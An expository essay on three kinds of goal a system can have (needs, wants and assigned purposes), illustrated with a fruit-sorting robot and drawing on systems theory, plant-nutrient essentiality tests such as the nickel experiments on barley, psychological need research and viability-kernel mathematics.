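# Needs, wants and assigned purposes: three kinds of goal a system can have, and how each is identified

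## Three senses in which a system can have a goal

A goal is an end that a system serves or pursues, and people ascribe goals to many kinds of things. Tugby's *Teleology*, an introduction to the philosophy of ends and functions, starts with the reader as an example of a goal-directed system, then adds a house plant, a thermostat and, more tentatively, the water cycle. Saying that a system has a goal can mean at least three different things. The system may need something to keep going or to work. It may want something, in the minimal sense that its behaviour pursues that thing. Or someone else may have given it a purpose. The three often coincide, so people may take evidence for one as evidence for another.

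Suppose a fruit packer buys a mobile robot to put apples in one crate and pears in another. The robot runs on a battery and can drive itself to a charging station. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) uses a very similar case to explain how a robot that learns by exploring on its own could still be useful to its owner.

A **need** is a condition without which a system fails to persist, develop or function, whether or not the system does anything to secure it. The robot needs charge because it stops when its battery is empty. A **want** is an outcome that the system's choices or actions pursue, whether or not the outcome is good for it. Calling this a want does not imply that the system has feelings. If the robot heads for the charging station whenever its battery runs low, and finds a way round when a pallet blocks the aisle, it wants charge. An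 **assigned purpose** is an end that a designer, owner or user has for the system. The robot's assigned purpose is to sort fruit.

An outcome can be a need, a want or an assigned purpose without being the other two. Without its battery gauge, the robot will sort until its battery is flat. It still needs charge, but nothing it does is aimed at getting any. Its owner will usually, but not always, want the battery full as a means to sorted fruit. *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour* (Wawerla and Vaughan, 2008) works out when a robot should stop work to recharge, assuming that the owner cares about the value of the work and not about how long the robot lasts. In the paper's model, work loses value over time by a factor β (between 0 and 1) per time step. If the first work period earns R₀ and each cycle of charging, travelling and working takes time T, a robot that always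 goes back to charge earns R₀ / (1 − β^T) over an endless run. A robot that never goes back earns R₀ plus a bonus, because it works with the energy it would have used on the return trip. When the work is very urgent, as in a rescue, β^T is close to zero, so the later cycles add almost nothing and the bonus is worth more than they are. The best policy is then to work until the battery is flat. Such a robot needs more charge after its first, but neither its own behaviour nor its owner's plans will provide it.

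A system can also have a want that matches neither a need nor an assigned purpose. Baldassarre and colleagues warn that exploring robots keep returning to whatever surprises them. Such a robot might start rolling pears off the belt because they bounce unpredictably. It would be pursuing an outcome that does nothing to keep it running and that its owner would want to prevent.

An outcome can be a system's purpose without being something the system needs or wants. On the day the robot is delivered, before anyone has installed the sorting software, the packer already intends it to sort fruit. The robot pursues nothing yet, and it would run just as well if the fruit stayed in a heap. (If the packer scraps robots that fail to sort, sorting becomes a condition of the robot's survival.) The kinds of goal are independent only in the sense that a particular outcome can be one kind without being another.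 Any robot with a purpose also has some needs, because anything physical that lasts needs something.

A need and a purpose compete for time even when they don't otherwise conflict. The textbook chapter *Embodied Cognitive Science* describes the "Fungus Eater", a thought experiment that the psychologist Masanao Toda proposed in 1961, in which a robot collects uranium ore on a distant planet and lives on a fungus that grows there. The robot earns reward for collecting ore, but every activity, including thinking, uses up fungus, and the robot dies when its store is empty. The chapter also gives a more everyday version, in which a robot collects soda cans. If it sits too long at its charger, the cans pile up until it can never clear them.

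### System, state, environment, feedback

A system, as the term is used here, is a set of related parts that together behave in a way the parts alone do not. Russell Ackoff's *Towards a System of Systems Concepts* (1971), an attempt to organise the field's vocabulary, defines a system only as a set of interrelated elements and does not mention a goal. The state of a system is the set of its relevant properties at a given moment. Any system has an unlimited number of properties, and which ones are relevant depends on the inquiry. For the robot, battery level and gripper position are probably relevant and the colour of the casing is not. A system's environment is everything outside it that can change the system's state by changing. The robot's environment includes the fruit, the belt and the charging station.

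The boundary between a system and its environment depends partly on the observer. In Ackoff's example, an architect treats a house and its heating as one system, a mechanical engineer treats the heating as the system and the house as its environment, and a social psychologist may treat the house as the environment of a family. Changing the boundary also changes the system's goals. The robot by itself needs a charging station, while the robot and the station together need mains electricity. A claim about what a system needs is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the system includes.

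Feedback is the use of results to correct behaviour. Ackoff describes it in organisations, where a controlling part compares actual outcomes with desired ones and adjusts what the organisation does to reduce the difference. The robot does the same when its camera shows that the gripper is two centimetres left of a pear and the arm moves right. Without feedback, it would keep dropping pears in the same place after the crate had been moved.

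### Ackoff's classification by behaviour

In a 1971 paper, Ackoff sorts wants into grades by how much a system can vary. He first distinguishes three kinds of change by their cause. A reaction is a change for which another event is sufficient, as when flipping a switch turns on a light. A response is a change for which another event is necessary but not sufficient, as when a person turns on a light because it has got dark. An act needs no change in the environment. Ackoff then asks whether a system's behaviour can vary under the same conditions, and whether its outcome can.

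| Type of system | Behaviour | Outcome | Ackoff's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-maintaining | Varies, but the triggering event settles it | Fixed | A heating system |
| Goal-seeking | Varies, and the system chooses | Fixed | An electronic maze rat |
| Purposive | Varies, and the system chooses | Varies, but the starting event settles it | A computer that plays several games |
| Purposeful | Varies, and the system chooses | Varies, and the system chooses | A human being |

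A heating system turns on when the room is colder than the setting and off when it is warmer. It can react to each event in only one way, but its different reactions lead to the same room temperature. Ackoff also puts the compass in this class, since it points to magnetic north in many surroundings. Such systems adapt but cannot learn, because learning means getting better at reaching a goal under unchanged conditions, which requires being able to choose between behaviours.

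The maze rat has a goal. When it hits a wall, it turns right. If a wall stops it again, it tries the opposite direction, and if that fails, it goes back the way it came. It keeps changing its response to the same kind of event, a wall, until it gets through. With a memory, it can store the path that worked and take it on the next run.

A computer that plays both tic-tac-toe and checkers pursues a different goal in each game. It chooses its moves, but an instruction from outside usually determines the game. Ackoff calls a system with several goals of this kind multi-goal-seeking, and purposive if the goals share a property, in this case winning. People are purposeful systems, which choose ends as well as means. They can therefore value outcomes differently, and Ackoff measures these values by how likely they are to bring about each outcome when all are available. He also distinguishes purposeful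 systems that seek ideals, which are outcomes they can approach without limit but never reach, such as observation without error.

The fruit robot could belong to several levels at once. A circuit that holds its battery voltage steady is state-maintaining. A routine that tries different angles until a grasp succeeds is goal-seeking. If an operator enters which fruit goes in which crate, the robot as a whole is purposive. According to Wawerla and Vaughan, the usual design makes a robot recharge when its battery falls below a fixed threshold. The threshold determines the goal, so the robot has still not chosen one when it drives off to charge.

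A system can qualify as purposeful, the highest category, more easily than Ackoff's talk of "will" suggests. In an example from the paper, one device pursues goal G₁ in environment E₁ and goal G₂ in E₂, a second device does the reverse, and a controller switches on one or the other at random. The combined system can reach either goal in either environment, so it counts as purposeful, though most people would hesitate to say that a random-number generator has will. Ackoff could fairly reply that the scheme classifies systems by what they do and leaves aside why they do it. But then varied outcomes are weak evidence of deliberation, because a short log of a robot that chooses at random might look just like the log of one that weighs its options.

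An observer also cannot infer the goals of a whole system from its parts. Ackoff imagines a room with two devices. One turns the lights on when the room gets too dim, and the other turns them off above a brightness lower than the lights produce. Each device on its own maintains a state, but together they make the lights go on and off forever. Devices can also combine into a goal-seeking system, as when one shuts the windows when a room cools and another lights the furnace if the room stays cold. An organisation's goals are even harder to identify because its parts are people with ends of their own, whereas an animal's organs, on Ackoff's account, never choose ends. In *Types of Systems and Models of Them*, Ackoff (2005) regroups systems into deterministic, animate, social and ecological ones and complains that people keep applying models of organisms to societies.

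The 1971 scheme is detailed, but it grades only wants. It records that a heating system holds a room at 20 degrees, but not whether the pipes would freeze at a lower setting, which concerns needs, or who chose 20 degrees, which concerns assigned purposes.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic ends

An older distinction concerns where an end comes from. In the traditional example, an acorn's end is to become an oak, and it would have that end even if no people existed. Philosophers call this kind of end intrinsic. A fork is for holding food only because people use it that way, so its end is extrinsic. The idea goes back to Aristotle's *Physics, Book II*, where natural things have a source of motion and rest within themselves, while a bed or a coat, considered as a bed or a coat, has none. Aristotle argued from cases in which nobody assigns an end, such as swallows building nests, spiders spinning webs,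 and plants sending their roots down for nourishment.

Bacon, Descartes and Spinoza objected to writers who explained nature by extrinsic ends, meaning its usefulness to people. The encyclopaedia article on teleology at New Advent says this habit did more than anything else to discredit explanations by purpose. It also repeats Voltaire's remark that noses were at least made for smelling, even if they were not made for spectacles.

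In a modern version of this contrast, Nicholson (2013, *Organisms ≠ Machines*) argues that an organism acts on its own behalf to maintain its own organisation, and that its parts produce and repair one another. A machine works for the benefit of its maker or user, and someone outside it has to build it and replace worn parts. In an example Nicholson takes from McLaughlin, an elephant's heart pumps for the good of the elephant, whereas the pump in an air conditioner serves the machine, which in turn serves its owner. Nicholson concludes that a whole machine has a function but a whole organism does not, because an organism's activity is not for anyone else.

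Some cases are hard to classify. People breed animals and grow crops for their own ends, so an apple tree in an orchard has an assigned purpose besides its own growth. Nicholson grants this and treats the purpose as a function that people add from outside. Colonies of ants or bees are harder, since a worker seems to serve the colony. Nicholson answers that these are the same cases in which biologists disagree about whether the colony is one organism or many. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas 2025) traces the argument through the twentieth century and shows that it is still unsettled.

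Assigned purposes are extrinsic by definition, but needs are not always intrinsic. The robot cannot regrow a worn gripper, so by Nicholson's test it has no ends of its own, yet it plainly needs charge. Wants fit the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic worst, because a robot that has learned to sort fruit pursues sorted fruit through its own actions but got that end from somebody else.

### Words that authors use differently

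These are working definitions, and the literature does not share them. Baldassarre and colleagues reserve "purpose" for what designers and users want, as here, but they call the robot's internal version of it a "desire" and use "need" only for a desire that a designer has hardwired. Their examples include a full battery and a stock of fruit pictures for training a classifier. In their terms, a robot with no built-in drive to recharge has no need for charge, whereas in this report's terms it needs charge but does not want it.

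Writers use "purposive" even less consistently. In Ackoff's scheme it describes a system that has several goals with a shared property and does not choose among them. Nicholson applies it to both organisms and machines. The Open University's teaching text *Purposeful and purposive behaviour* follows the systems theorist Peter Checkland, for whom purposeful behaviour is willed and purposive behaviour is any behaviour to which an observer can attribute a purpose. The text goes further and claims that someone always attributes a system's purpose to it, so a prison might be a system for rehabilitating criminals or for training them, depending on who is looking. This claim is reasonable for assigned purposes but much less plausible for needs, since a flat battery stops the robot whatever purpose anyone attributes to it.

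### How to identify each kind

Each kind of goal requires different evidence. To find out what the robot needs, an engineer studies how it is built and tests what happens when things are removed. The robot stops without its battery but idles unharmed without the pears, so it needs the battery and not the pears. Its behaviour is a poor guide to its needs, because it may never seek what it depends on.

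An observer can infer what a robot wants by giving it alternatives and putting obstacles in its way. For example, the observer can check whether a fruit-sorting robot with a half-full battery sorts the fruit on the belt or goes to charge, and whether it follows a crate that someone has moved or goes to the crate's old spot. These choices support only an inference, since several goals may fit them. A robot that goes to its charging station every evening may be pursuing charge or the warm corner where the station stands, and the observer can find out which only with a test that separates the two.

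To identify the robot's assigned purpose, one has to look beyond the robot to the designer's specification, the packer's order and how the staff use it each day. These may conflict. If the packer decides to use the robot for carrying crates instead, its assigned purpose changes immediately, even though its wiring is the same.

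## Finding needs by taking things away

Since the nineteenth century, biologists have tested what plants need the way an engineer would test the fruit robot, by removing things and watching what fails. This is harder than it looks because the result depends on which failure the experimenter watches for and whether the removal was complete.

A claim of need has the form "system S needs thing X for end E in circumstances C". The claim is true if, given C, S cannot reach E without X. In modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, this is □(E → X), where the arrow means "only if" and the box means "in every course of events that C allows".

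Changing any of the parts can change the answer. The robot needs charge to sort fruit, but not to stand in a museum. It needs a battery if it has to drive around the warehouse, but not if someone bolts it down next to a wall socket. If two models of charger fit, it needs one of them, but neither in particular. A need is a necessary condition, not a sufficient one, so a fully charged robot with a broken gripper still can't sort fruit.

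A deprivation test checks the conditional directly. The experimenter holds C constant, takes X away and sees whether E fails, then gives X back and sees whether E returns. Without the last step, the experimenter can't tell whether E failed because X was missing or because the act of removing X did damage.

### Ends that a system can and cannot give up

In *Claims of Need* (1985), the philosopher David Wiggins discusses someone who says he needs £200 to buy a suit. If the suit costs £200, the claim is true. A friend can still reply that he doesn't need £200, because he doesn't need the suit. The friend uses "need" in a stronger sense, which Wiggins calls absolute or categorical. A person needs something absolutely if going without it will harm them, whatever they choose.

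Both senses have the same logical form. In the absolute sense, the end E is always avoiding harm, and the person cannot drop it. The man no longer needs £200 if he decides against the suit, but a diabetic needs insulin whatever they decide. Wiggins adds that a want depends partly on how a person thinks of what they want, while a need depends on how the world is. People can therefore need a vitamin that nobody has discovered.

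Absolute needs still vary in strength. Wiggins asks how bad the harm would be and how soon it would come, how far circumstances would have to change before the need disappeared, and whether a substitute would do. A commuter in a town without buses may need a car, but a new bus route would end that need, while the need for water would remain.

G. E. M. Anscombe made a related point about plants in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958). Saying that a plant needs a certain environment means that it won't flourish without it. The plant has this need whether or not a gardener wants it to flourish, though what the gardener wants may determine what they do about it. Anscombe treats a machine's need for oil in the same way.

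The remark is right once somebody has settled what flourishing is, but settling that is the difficult part. A grower would count a lettuce that makes crisp leaves and never sets seed as a success, even though it fails to reproduce. What a lettuce needs in order to make crisp leaves is a matter of fact, and so is what it needs in order to set seed, but the needs differ. Some philosophers think an organism's own organisation determines the end, so the observer would have nothing to choose. Plant scientists picked an end they could measure.

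### The test for an essential element

Early researchers tried to infer what a plant needs from what it contains. The chemist Justus von Liebig believed that plants had a constant composition, which would show what they needed. Lawes and Gilbert demonstrated in 1851 that neither the presence of an element in a plant nor its concentration reliably shows whether the plant needs it. Plants take up many substances they don't need, and more than half the elements in the periodic table have been found in their tissues. The botanist Julius Sachs therefore proposed in 1865 that an element is essential if a plant cannot complete its growth cycle without it. Sachs knew that this would be difficult to test, because it is almost impossible to keep every trace of an element out of the water, the salts and the seed.

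Purer solutions lengthened the list quickly in the 1920s and 1930s. Arnon and Stout (1939), in *The Essentiality of Certain Elements in Minute Quantity for Plants*, set out the test that most plant scientists still use. An element is essential only if it meets three criteria:

1. **Life cycle.** Without the element, the plant cannot complete the vegetative or reproductive stage of its life.
2. **Irreplaceability.** Only this element can prevent or correct the deficiency.
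3. **Directness.** The element takes part in the plant's own nutrition, apart from any good it does by correcting the microbes or chemistry of the soil.

The life-cycle criterion rules out elements that a plant merely contains or merely benefits from. A crop may grow taller when a farmer adds salt to the soil, but Arnon and Stout did not accept this kind of response as proof that the plant needs the salt.

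The irreplaceability criterion excludes any element whose work another element can do. If either of two elements would serve, the plant needs one of the pair, so it would be a mistake to list both as essential. Wiggins raises the same question about substitutes, and an experimenter can answer it by adding the candidates one at a time.

The directness criterion excludes elements that help the plant only through their effect on something else. Soybeans house bacteria in their roots that turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Kutman (2013) explains in *The Essential and Beneficial Roles of Nickel in Growth of Soybean* that these bacteria use a nickel-containing enzyme, hydrogenase, that the plant does not make. If a soybean suffered without nickel only because its bacteria did, nickel would not meet the criterion for the plant alone, but it would for the plant and its bacteria taken as one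 system.

### Three generations of barley

Nickel is the most recent addition to the usual list of 17 essential elements, and its role in an enzyme was known before it was shown to be essential. In 1975 Dixon and colleagues found nickel in urease, which breaks urea down into carbon dioxide and ammonia, a form of nitrogen that plants can use. Without nickel, urea builds up and kills cells. Liu, Simonne and Li, in *Nickel Nutrition in Plants*, describe legumes whose leaves accumulated urea to 2.5% of their dry weight and died at the tips. In 1983 Eskew and colleagues found the same build-up in soybeans that got their nitrogen in forms other than urea, so the plants were making the urea themselves.

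Damage to leaf tips does not show that a plant cannot complete its life cycle without nickel, however. Plants need so little nickel that a seed can carry enough for the plant that grows from it. According to Liu and colleagues, up to 70% of the nickel in a shoot can move into its seeds. Kutman later found that soybeans grown from nickel-rich seed avoided urea damage without an outside supply of nickel. According to Macmillan's *Apply What You've Learned*, a set of textbook exercises, earlier studies had grown a single generation without nickel and concluded that plants did not need it. Those studies had removed nickel only from the water, so the plants could still use the nickel in their seeds.

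Brown, Welch and Cary (1987), in *Nickel*, solved this by using up the reserve. They divided a nutrient solution containing less than 30 nanograms of nickel per litre into three parts. One part received no nickel, and the others were brought to 0.6 and 1.0 micromolar nickel sulphate, so even the lower dose contained over a thousand times as much nickel as the untreated solution. They grew barley in each solution for three generations and harvested seeds from the third generation. They measured the nickel in some of these seeds and tried to germinate the rest in a nickel-free medium.

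| Nickel sulphate added (micromolar) | Seed mass per plant (grams) | Seeds per plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.3 | 175 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 179 |
| 1.0 | 8.4 | 195 |

Plants deprived of nickel produced 13% less seed by mass and 10% fewer seeds than the plants with the most nickel, and the averages alone do not show whether these differences are more than chance. The need for nickel became clear only when the seeds were germinated. Grain from deprived plants that contained 40 to 80 nanograms of nickel per gram germinated 50% less than grain from well-supplied plants, and the seedlings that did come up were weak. Grain with less than 30 nanograms per gram did not germinate at all.

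Brown and colleagues traced the failure to germinate back to the parent plant, whose grain did not fill and mature properly after the embryo had formed. Kutman adds that the dead seeds still failed to germinate after soaking in a nickel solution, which fits damage done earlier. Macmillan's account, which treats making seeds and germinating as separate processes and only one of them as dependent on nickel, is therefore too simple. Barley needs nickel by a certain time, so the circumstances C in the claim have to include when the supply arrives.

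Nickel meets the life-cycle criterion on this evidence. Adding nickel to the solution also cured the parent plants completely, so the removal procedure had not caused their symptoms. The cure alone does not show that only nickel would work, but other groups had tried aluminium, cobalt, chromium, cadmium, lead, tin and vanadium, and none could replace it. A Cornell University thesis on cereals, also titled *Nickel*, found that no other essential element relieved the deficiency either. The evidence that nickel acts directly is its role in urease, which *Nickel in agri-food systems*, a 2026 review, still describes as nickel's best-established function in plants.

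The weakest step is the last one, where *Nickel*, the 1987 paper, concludes that all higher plants need the element because legumes and cereals both do. Researchers have shown that the life cycle fails without nickel in only a few species. The general claim is still reasonable, since plants in general produce urea and need urease to recycle its nitrogen, but it is inferred from this shared chemistry rather than shown by deprivation. American fertiliser officials did not recognise nickel as a plant nutrient until 2004.

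### Widening the definition of a plant nutrient

Some plant scientists now think the 1939 test is too narrow. *What Is a 4R Plant Nutrient?* (Bruulsema and Nigon, 2023) presents a proposed definition under which a mineral nutrient is any element that is "essential or beneficial" for a plant's growth and development, or for the quality of the harvested product. The word "essential" would keep roughly its old meaning, but an element would no longer have to be essential to count as a nutrient. In November 2023 the American association of fertiliser officials and the International Organization for Standardization were considering the change. Bruulsema works for Plant Nutrition Canada and Nigon for The Fertilizer Institute, and a wider definition would let their industry sell more products as nutrients, which is a reason to check the arguments carefully but not to dismiss them.

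An element's absence from the list of essential elements is weak evidence that plants can do without it, because the life-cycle criterion arguably depends in part on chemists' skill. Barley needed nickel long before anyone could purify a solution well enough to show it. Supporters of the strict test can accept this, since a need that nobody can yet demonstrate is still a need, and Arnon and Stout expected the list to grow.

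In 1999 the plant physiologist Emanuel Epstein objected to other parts of the test. A plant can be severely short of an element and still complete its life cycle. Epstein also thought it wrong to require knowledge of a direct role, because researchers had established that plants need boron decades before they identified its first definite role in 1996. Macmillan Learning's *Nickel Is an Essential Element for Plants* omits the directness criterion and keeps the other two. But without that criterion, elements that merely cure a problem in the soil would pass the test, so it might be better to require evidence against indirect effects without requiring a known mechanism.

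What a plant needs can also depend on its circumstances. Silicon does little for most plants in comfortable laboratory conditions, but it helps them withstand drought, salt and disease, and crops in a field nearly always face some stress. Rice mutants that take up little silicon grow poorly outdoors. Needs also differ between species. Sun and colleagues found in 2020 that tea, which is adapted to acid soils, stops producing new roots without aluminium, an element not considered essential for plants in general. A claim about what plants need in normal conditions therefore depends on which plants are chosen as S and which conditions are chosen as C.

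Growers also care about ends other than a completed life cycle. Many harvest lettuce before it flowers, for example. Kutman found that extra nickel raised the grain yield of wheat that presumably already had enough, as long as nitrogen was plentiful. *Hidden Nickel Deficiency?* reports that adding nickel to the soil increased soybean grain yields. The same element can therefore be essential in one amount and beneficial in a larger one. At still higher levels, it can be toxic. Liu and colleagues give 10 milligrams per kilogram of plant tissue as generally toxic to sensitive species, about a hundred times the level below which several crops become deficient.

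| End | Element | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Producing viable seed | Nickel, for barley | The grain fails to germinate |
| Growing new roots | Aluminium, for tea | Root growth stops |
| Good growth under field stress | Silicon, for rice | Plants grow poorly |
| Feeding people well | Selenium and iodine, in various crops | The crop usually yields as much, but eaters may lack the element |

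The last row is different in kind. Finland has added selenium to fertilisers and China has added iodine, although Bruulsema and Nigon acknowledge that these elements rarely improve yields. People need the iodine, which the plant only carries. Here, "the quality of the harvested product" is an assigned purpose, but the proposed definition lists it with the plant's needs. That may suit a fertiliser label, which has to show farmers what is useful, but it makes the list a worse guide to what plants need.

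Arnon had already given the best reply to the whole proposal in 1952, when he distinguished essentiality, which concerns physiological function, from what agriculture requires. On this view the strict test is sound, and regulators misused it by turning it into a rule about what companies may sell. They have also applied it inconsistently. Under European Union rules, sodium and cobalt count as nutrients, though textbooks call them only beneficial, while chlorine does not, though textbooks call it essential. A looser rule could let companies sell useless products as nutrients. The proposal's supporters recognise this risk and would require evidence of benefit for a particular species, environment or function.

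### Psychological needs

Psychologists are not allowed to raise three generations of children without friends to test whether people need friends, so they have to rely on brief deprivation, deprivation that has already happened, or signs that usually accompany a need.

Livia Tomova and colleagues studied brief deprivation in *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger* (2020). Forty adults spent ten hours alone on one day and ten hours without food on another. After isolation, pictures of people socialising produced a response in a midbrain region associated with craving, much as pictures of food did after fasting. This is good evidence that isolated people want company, but weaker evidence that they need it, because people can crave things they don't need, such as cigarettes. Ten hours is also far too short to show lasting harm.

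The Bucharest Early Intervention Project could study the harm done by deprivation because the children were already deprived. Charles Nelson and colleagues, in *Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children* (2007), randomly assigned 136 children in Romanian institutions to foster care or to care as usual. The fostered children later scored higher on intelligence tests, especially those who had moved youngest. The study corresponds to the half of the barley experiment in which the deprived plants got their nickel back. But foster care supplies affection, conversation, toys and individual attention all at once, so the result doesn't show which of them the children had needed.

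Clean removal is impossible, so psychologists have drawn up criteria for identifying needs. In *The Need to Belong* (1995), Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary list nine for a fundamental motivation. It should operate in all but adverse conditions, affect emotion, steer thought, cause ill effects when thwarted, and prompt behaviour that aims to satisfy it and eases off once it is satisfied. It should also be universal, not derive from another motive, influence many kinds of behaviour, and have effects beyond immediate psychological functioning. They argue that belonging meets these criteria, since people everywhere form bonds easily, resist breaking them, and tend to have worse health without them.

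Only the criterion about ill effects tests for a need in the sense used here. Several of the others test for a want. Barley needs nickel but would fail those criteria, because it has no thoughts or feelings about nickel. The list describes something that people both need and pursue, so it could miss a need that people do nothing to satisfy.

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, a theory of motivation, is closer to the botanists' approach. *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits* (2000) defines psychological needs as innate "nutriments" that people require for growth, integrity and well-being. Deci and Ryan name three needs, which are autonomy, the sense of acting by one's own will; competence, the sense of being effective; and relatedness, the sense of connection to others. A person can need these without wanting them. In *Basic Psychological Need Theory* (2020), Maarten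 Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Bart Soenens set out criteria for adding to the list. Among other things, a new need must be inherent rather than acquired, distinct from the existing needs, universal, and essential, meaning that satisfying it supports well-being and frustrating it causes harm.

In *What Is Satisfying About Satisfying Events?* (2001), Kennon Sheldon, Andrew Elliot and colleagues compared ten candidate needs: autonomy, competence, relatedness, self-esteem, security, pleasure and stimulation, physical thriving, self-actualisation and meaning, popularity and influence, and money and luxury. Students recalled the most satisfying event of a recent period, rated how strongly they had felt each of the ten during it, and reported their emotions at the time. A strong candidate should have a high average rating and correlate with positive emotion.

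Across three studies, autonomy, competence and relatedness were consistently among the top four needs on both measures, and self-esteem also ranked high. Money, popularity, physical thriving and self-actualisation ranked lower. The broad pattern held in the United States and South Korea, though self-esteem came first among the Americans and relatedness among the Koreans. In the last study, participants also answered questions about unsatisfying events, and the pattern was much the same, except that a lack of security was more prominent.

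The design cleverly avoids the ethical problem, but it measures what stands out in good and bad moments, not what people can't do without. Students need food, but physical thriving ranked low because they already had enough to eat, so food didn't make their best moments memorable. The result for security also fits this explanation, because people may notice security mainly when it is missing. Self-esteem has a different problem, which is that it may rise because someone has done well or feels loved. That would make it a sign that other needs are satisfied, not a need itself.

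Frank Martela and Ryan applied a stricter test to beneficence, the sense of doing good for others, in *Distinguishing Between Basic Psychological Needs and Basic Wellness Enhancers* (2020). People who felt more beneficent reported greater well-being, even after controlling for the three established needs. But frustrated beneficence did not predict ill-being after controlling for those needs. Martela and Ryan therefore classed beneficence as a "wellness enhancer", the psychological counterpart of a beneficial element. The botanists' distinction carries over well to psychology, but their method does not, because the study correlated people's answers and did not take beneficence away from anyone.

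The same limit applies to a much larger body of evidence on the three established needs. *Need Support and Need Thwarting* (Joshua Howard, Gavin Slemp and Xiao Wang, 2025) pooled hundreds of student samples. Support from teachers and parents was associated mainly with satisfied needs and well-being, while thwarting was associated more strongly with frustration and poorer well-being. The theory predicts this pattern if thwarting is an active harm and more than an absence of support. But the same pattern would appear if unhappy students judged their teachers more harshly, or if teachers became more controlling with students who were already struggling.

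## Deriving needs from how a system keeps itself going

Someone with a good model of a system can sometimes calculate what the system needs, instead of removing things from it to see whether it fails. Such experiments can be slow or impractical. Botanists had to grow three generations of barley to show that it needs nickel, and psychologists can rarely remove the things they study. For the calculation to work, the model has to specify what counts as failure and how each action the system can take changes its state.

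### Essential variables and the viability kernel

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), used the term "essential variables" for the quantities that must stay within certain limits if a system is to survive. *Goal-directedness*, an encyclopaedia entry on Principia Cybernetica Web, gives the example of human body temperature, which has to stay between about 35 and 40 degrees Celsius.

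A system may control a variable that is not essential to it. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees, but it would work just as well in a room at 10. It can't work without electricity, but it does nothing to secure it. Holding a variable steady is therefore evidence that the system has a want. To find out whether the system also has a need, we have to see what happens to it when the variable drifts.

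The fruit robot's charge is an essential variable, because the robot stops at zero. But a robot with some charge now may have no way of avoiding a flat battery later. The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin built a theory around this difference. Let K be the set of states in which every essential variable is within its limits. The **viability kernel** of K is the set of states from which some course of action keeps the system in K indefinitely:

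Viab(K) = {x₀ ∈ K : there are actions u₀, u₁, u₂, … such that xₜ ∈ K for all t ≥ 0}

Here xₜ is the state at time t, uₜ is the action taken then, and the next state is xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ). A system inside K but outside the kernel still works, though it will eventually fail whatever it does.

Suppose the robot moves one metre per time step, using 2 units of charge, or stands still, using 1. Its state is its distance d from the charger and its charge b, and K contains every state with b above zero. An engineer can find the kernel by elimination, first crossing out every state from which all actions lead straight to failure, then every state from which all actions lead to a crossed-out state, and so on until nothing changes. At 30 metres from the charger, the first round eliminates charges of 1 unit or less and the second those of 2 units or less, because the robot can put off failure by standing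 still. The highest eliminated charge rises by one unit per round and stops at 60, since a robot with more than 60 units can drive straight to the charger and arrive with some left. In general, the kernel contains the states where b > 2d.

At 30 metres, the robot needs more than 60 units, whatever it is trying to do. This need has the same form as barley's need for nickel. The end is to stay within the limits, and the circumstances are the rules of the model. Small details of those rules can greatly change what the robot needs. If standing still used no charge, a robot with one unit left could park anywhere and remain viable forever, so it would not need to reach the charger.

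The calculation can also show a need before anything goes wrong. Suppose the battery holds 200 units and the robot drives 60 metres straight out from its charger. It arrives with 80 units and no visible fault, but it needs more than 120 to get back. A deprivation test would reveal this only once the robot had stopped. The calculation also exposes a weakness in the fixed recharging threshold that Wawerla and Vaughan describe as the usual design. A robot that turns back when its charge falls to 60 units is safe only if it is then less than 30 metres from the charger.

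However, the kernel depends on the model. A second charger would enlarge it, and a pallet that forced the robot onto a longer route would shrink it. If a worker always carried stranded robots back to the charger, a flat battery might not count as failure. The definition also requires only that a viable course of action exists, and a robot may be unable to identify it.

### Scrambling what a system knows

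Suppose the robot is in a long corridor with its charger 30 metres away, but its map does not show in which direction. With 70 units of charge it is inside the kernel, because driving in the right direction would get it to the charger. If it picks a direction at random, it will run out of charge half the time. To survive a wrong guess, it would have to drive 30 metres one way and 60 metres back, which takes more than 180 units. A correct map therefore reduces the charge it needs to be sure of reaching the charger by 120 units.

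Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, give a general way to measure how much a system's survival depends on information. They start with the joint distribution p(x₀, y₀), which gives the probability of each combination of system state x₀ and environment state y₀. If a bird remembers where it has hidden food, for example, the state of its brain is correlated with the state of the forest. The method breaks this correlation by replacing the joint distribution with the product p(x₀)p(y₀). Every brain state and every arrangement of food is as probable as before, but one no longer carries information about the other. The system and environment then follow their usual dynamics for a time τ, and the value of the information is the resulting loss of viability:

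ΔV = V(p_τ) − V(p̂_τ)

Here p_τ is the distribution of the system's states at time τ without scrambling, and p̂_τ is the distribution with scrambling. The viability function V measures the system's "degree of existence". Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy, V(p) = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), which is high when the system is likely to be in one of a few states and low when its probability is spread over many states. They use it because few arrangements of matter are alive. They cite an estimate that only about one in 2^46,000,000 arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium makes a living one.

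Rocks, hurricanes and birds illustrate the method. Rocks swapped between fields would be no more likely to crumble within a year, and hurricanes moved to other patches of warm ocean would last about as long over the next hour. But birds that store food would often starve within a year if someone moved them to random forests, so information has a high value for them. The value of information can also be negative, as for a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

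In a simulated example, food lies in one of five places in a row, each equally likely. An agent starts in the middle with exact information about where the food is, moves towards it, and eats once it is within one place of it. An agent that goes too long without food enters a "death" state, which it has almost no chance of escaping. The agent starts with log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, of information, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Scrambling all of this information lowers the agent's viability after five time steps by about 22.1 bits. That loss, measured as entropy, is about 9.5 times the minimum entropy needed to acquire the information.

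The agent needs only some of the information. It can eat at once if the food is in any of the three middle places, so it needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in between. These possibilities have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and telling them apart takes 2 × 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) + 0.6 × log₂(1/0.6), or about 1.37 bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert find this amount by scrambling as much information as they can without lowering viability, then measuring what remains.

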